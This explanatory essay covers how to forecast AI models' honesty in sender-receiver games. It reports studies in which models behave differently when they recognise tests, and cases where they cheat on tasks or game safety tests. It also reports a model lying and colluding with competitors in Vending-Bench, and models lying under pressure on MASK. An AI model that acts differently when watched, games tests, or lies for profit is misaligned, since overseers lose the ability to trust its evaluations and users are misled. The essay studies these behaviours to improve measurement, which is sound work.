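Some people cheat less when an experimenter can check, and a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the new model's test results, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had been modest so far. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the senders in *Truthful AI Advisors*, where the prompts included a numerical bias and payoff formulas, which few real customers would provide. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

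In one small experiment, a model cheated much less when told that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and this comparison covered a single task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

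Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded with competitors for profit in a simulated vending business, and often justified its actions by noting that nobody real would be hurt. The model still refused to commit insurance fraud.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its performance substantially when the stated purpose was correct and lowered its performance when the stated purpose was wrong. The study did not concern honesty, but its result matters for sender-receiver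 games because their purpose is easy to mistake. A model might treat the game as a test of honesty and tell the truth, or as a test of strategy in which bluffing is acceptable.

The forecaster therefore needs to know how often recognising a test affects a model's choices, and in which direction. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) argues that the model's system card gives little or no indication of how its behaviour changed.

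A short calculation shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Suppose a model tells the truth in 80 percent of trials, and recognition influences its choice in 43 percent of them. If it always tells the truth in those trials, its rate in the remaining trials is

(0.80 − 0.43)/0.57 = 0.65

If instead all of its lies occur in the trials that recognition influences, it tells the truth in all the others. Receivers who follow 80 percent of messages would choose correctly 59 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent in the second. To narrow this range, the forecaster would have to vary what the model believes about the test, because running more trials would not help.

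In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to report full results from tests of extreme misconduct because the model had so often recognised that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Honesty under pressure

If a model's honesty in games reflects a general disposition, other tests of honesty should give similar results. The best known is MASK, which *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced to measure whether models knowingly make false statements. The test first asks the model neutral questions to find out what it believes. A second prompt then pressures it to say something else, for example by giving it the role of a company representative with a bad fact to hide. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, so a false statement that it believes does not count as a lie.

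*The MASK Benchmark* tested 30 models in 2025 and found that they lied in 20 to 60 percent of cases, according to a summary of the paper. Instructing the models to be honest improved honesty by about 12 percent. The top scores have since risen. Scores on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK* range from about 42 to 96 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95. Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, scored 95.4, the same as the best earlier Claude models, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of its system card.

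These scores are lenient because a model earns credit whenever it does not lie. Scale Labs counts evasive answers as honest, along with cases where the model has no stable belief, and together these make up about 25 to 35 percent of responses. If they make up 30 percent for a model that scores 50, the model lied in 50 of the 70 cases where it had a belief and made a clear statement, or 71 percent. In a sender-receiver game, evasion also leaves the receiver without the information, which may be what a self-interested sender wants.

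High honesty scores do not always carry over to new models either. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models and more often followed system prompts asking it to assert things it knew to be false. It is also unclear whether more capable models lie more or less. The forum post *Smarter models lie less* found that more capable models tended to lie less on MASK, but warned that they might be recognising that the scenarios were fictional. By contrast, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of seven newer models fit the original pattern, in which models trained with more computing power lied more, though two were much more honest than that pattern predicts.

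The same models look very different on MASK and on the cheap-talk benchmark in *Truthful AI Advisors*. GPT-4o scored 60 on MASK and Llama 3.3 70B scored 52, so they lied in 40 and 48 percent of cases. On the cheap-talk benchmark, these two and the other original models revealed most of what they knew about the state. The results are compatible because the cheap-talk benchmark did not check whether messages were true.

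The two kinds of test also apply different pressures. In MASK, the pressure usually comes from the situation or from someone who wants a false statement, and in some prompts that person asks for it outright. In a sender-receiver game, it comes from the payoff. A model can resist one pressure and yield to the other. Some customer-service agents, for example, rarely lied for the company's profit but lied when told to. MASK is therefore the closer guide for a company that might instruct its model to mislead customers, while a game with a profitable lie is closer for a company that only rewards sales.

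Neither test measures how often models lie in ordinary use. Scale Labs' contributors wrote the MASK prompts to make a set of older models lie, so the prompts are harder than typical conversations.

### Estimating a model's preferences

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, the economists Chen, Hansen and Lu propose making games a formal part of AI regulation. Evaluators would have a model play standard games, then fit a utility function describing how much weight the model's choices give to its own payoff, inequality and other motives. They could use the function to predict the model's behaviour at payoffs it has not yet faced, and compare that behaviour with people's.

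In their demonstration, GPT-4o played Prisoner's Dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. The estimates below measure how much a player dislikes being ahead, dislikes being behind, and values acting as it would want everyone to act.

| Motive | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt (being ahead) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Envy (being behind) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kantian weight | about 0 | 0.10 |

A few hundred training examples were enough to change these preferences. Training on the choices of a partly Kantian player also raised the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safety training) from 0.22 to 0.84. It did not reduce hallucinations, which are false statements made by mistake.

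Under the proposal, independent evaluators would certify a model for a particular use, and the certificate would lapse when the developer changed the model, its prompt or its tools. Developers that disclosed information about how they trained the model and passed the tests would be legally presumed not to have been negligent. Under a stricter version, high-impact systems would need insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand certification.

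The proposal fits the evidence that models change between versions, but the estimates say little about lying. Suppose that telling the truth leaves the sender and receiver with $10 each, while a lie that the receiver is sure to believe gives the sender $20 and the receiver nothing. In the usual formula, a player subtracts the guilt parameter times the amount by which it is ahead. At GPT-4o's estimate, the lie is worth

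20 − 0.67 × 20 = 6.6

which is less than the 10 from telling the truth, so the formula predicts honesty. At the human estimate the lie is worth 15.2, and the formula predicts a lie. Now suppose the lie gives the sender $20 but still leaves the receiver with $10. For GPT-4o it is worth 13.3, and the formula predicts a lie here too.

The formula has no term for a lying cost, and the three games could not have revealed one because they did not require players to make any statements. The trust game, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a test of "fiduciary honesty", measures whether a player returns money entrusted to it. A model could return the money and still misreport what the investment earned. Concern about inequality can even cause lies, as Cabrales and colleagues found with human senders who wanted to keep the receiver from earning more than they did.

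GPT-4o's choices also barely responded to changes in the payoffs. Chen and colleagues call such models "nice but naïve". The fitted function assumes that GPT-4o weighs payoffs against each other, but the model's choices show little sign of that, so the function is a doubtful guide to how it would behave at higher stakes.

Chen and colleagues anticipate that a developer might train a model to recognise standard games and play them fairly. They propose varying the payoffs and settings, treating fair play that ignores the payoffs as a warning sign, and punishing deliberate evasion, as emissions law penalises the use of devices that detect a test. Varying the payoffs may not be enough if models recognise tests from other clues. The warning sign also works poorly in tests of lying, because a model that never lied would ignore the payoffs too.

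### What a forecaster would need to measure

A direct approach is to vary how much the model can gain by lying, while setting the receivers' level of trust and stating it in the prompt. The table gives the value of a lie, (2p − 1)g, in twelve versions of the two-option game.

| Messages that receivers follow | Gain of $1 | Gain of $10 | Gain of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 65% | $0.30 | $3 | $30 |
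| 80% | $0.60 | $6 | $60 |
| 95% | $0.90 | $9 | $90 |

In the top row, lying earns nothing, so false messages must come from mistakes or from some motive other than profit. In the other rows, the lying rate at each value estimates the share of cases in which the lying cost is below that value. If the rate stays flat from 30 cents to $90, the model is probably following a rule about honesty, and a forecast for somewhat higher stakes is fairly safe. If the rate climbs steadily, the forecaster should expect more lies at stakes above those tested.

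The same design can check the formula. The expected gain from lying is $6 both when receivers follow 80 percent of messages and the gain is $10, and when they follow 65 percent and the gain is $20. If the model lies at very different rates in these two versions, its choices are not based on comparing the expected gain with a lying cost, and the formula cannot predict its behaviour elsewhere.

Each message should state the fact in a full sentence, so that it is clearly true or false. Beforehand, the experimenter should ask a neutral question to establish that the model knows the answer. The experimenter should also repeat the game with different descriptions of its purpose, since Hsu and Arnesen found that a model's idea of the purpose matters more than being told it is in a test.

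Detecting rare lies requires many trials. If a model tells no lies in n trials, its true lying rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Taylor and Bergen ran 144 trials in each condition, which gives a limit of about 2 percent. An AI adviser that has a million conversations a day could therefore pass such a test and still lie in about 20,000 of them.

An auditor could also check the forecast against real conversations where the truth is on record, such as those in which customers ask about refunds. The auditor would compare the model's answers with the company's rules to see whether the model lies as often as forecast.

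These rates apply to only one version of a model. Small models made more false claims in several tasks after researchers trained them to win customers or votes, and a company that trains its adviser to make sales may change it in the same way. The forecaster needs to measure the version customers will use and repeat the measurements whenever the company retrains it.
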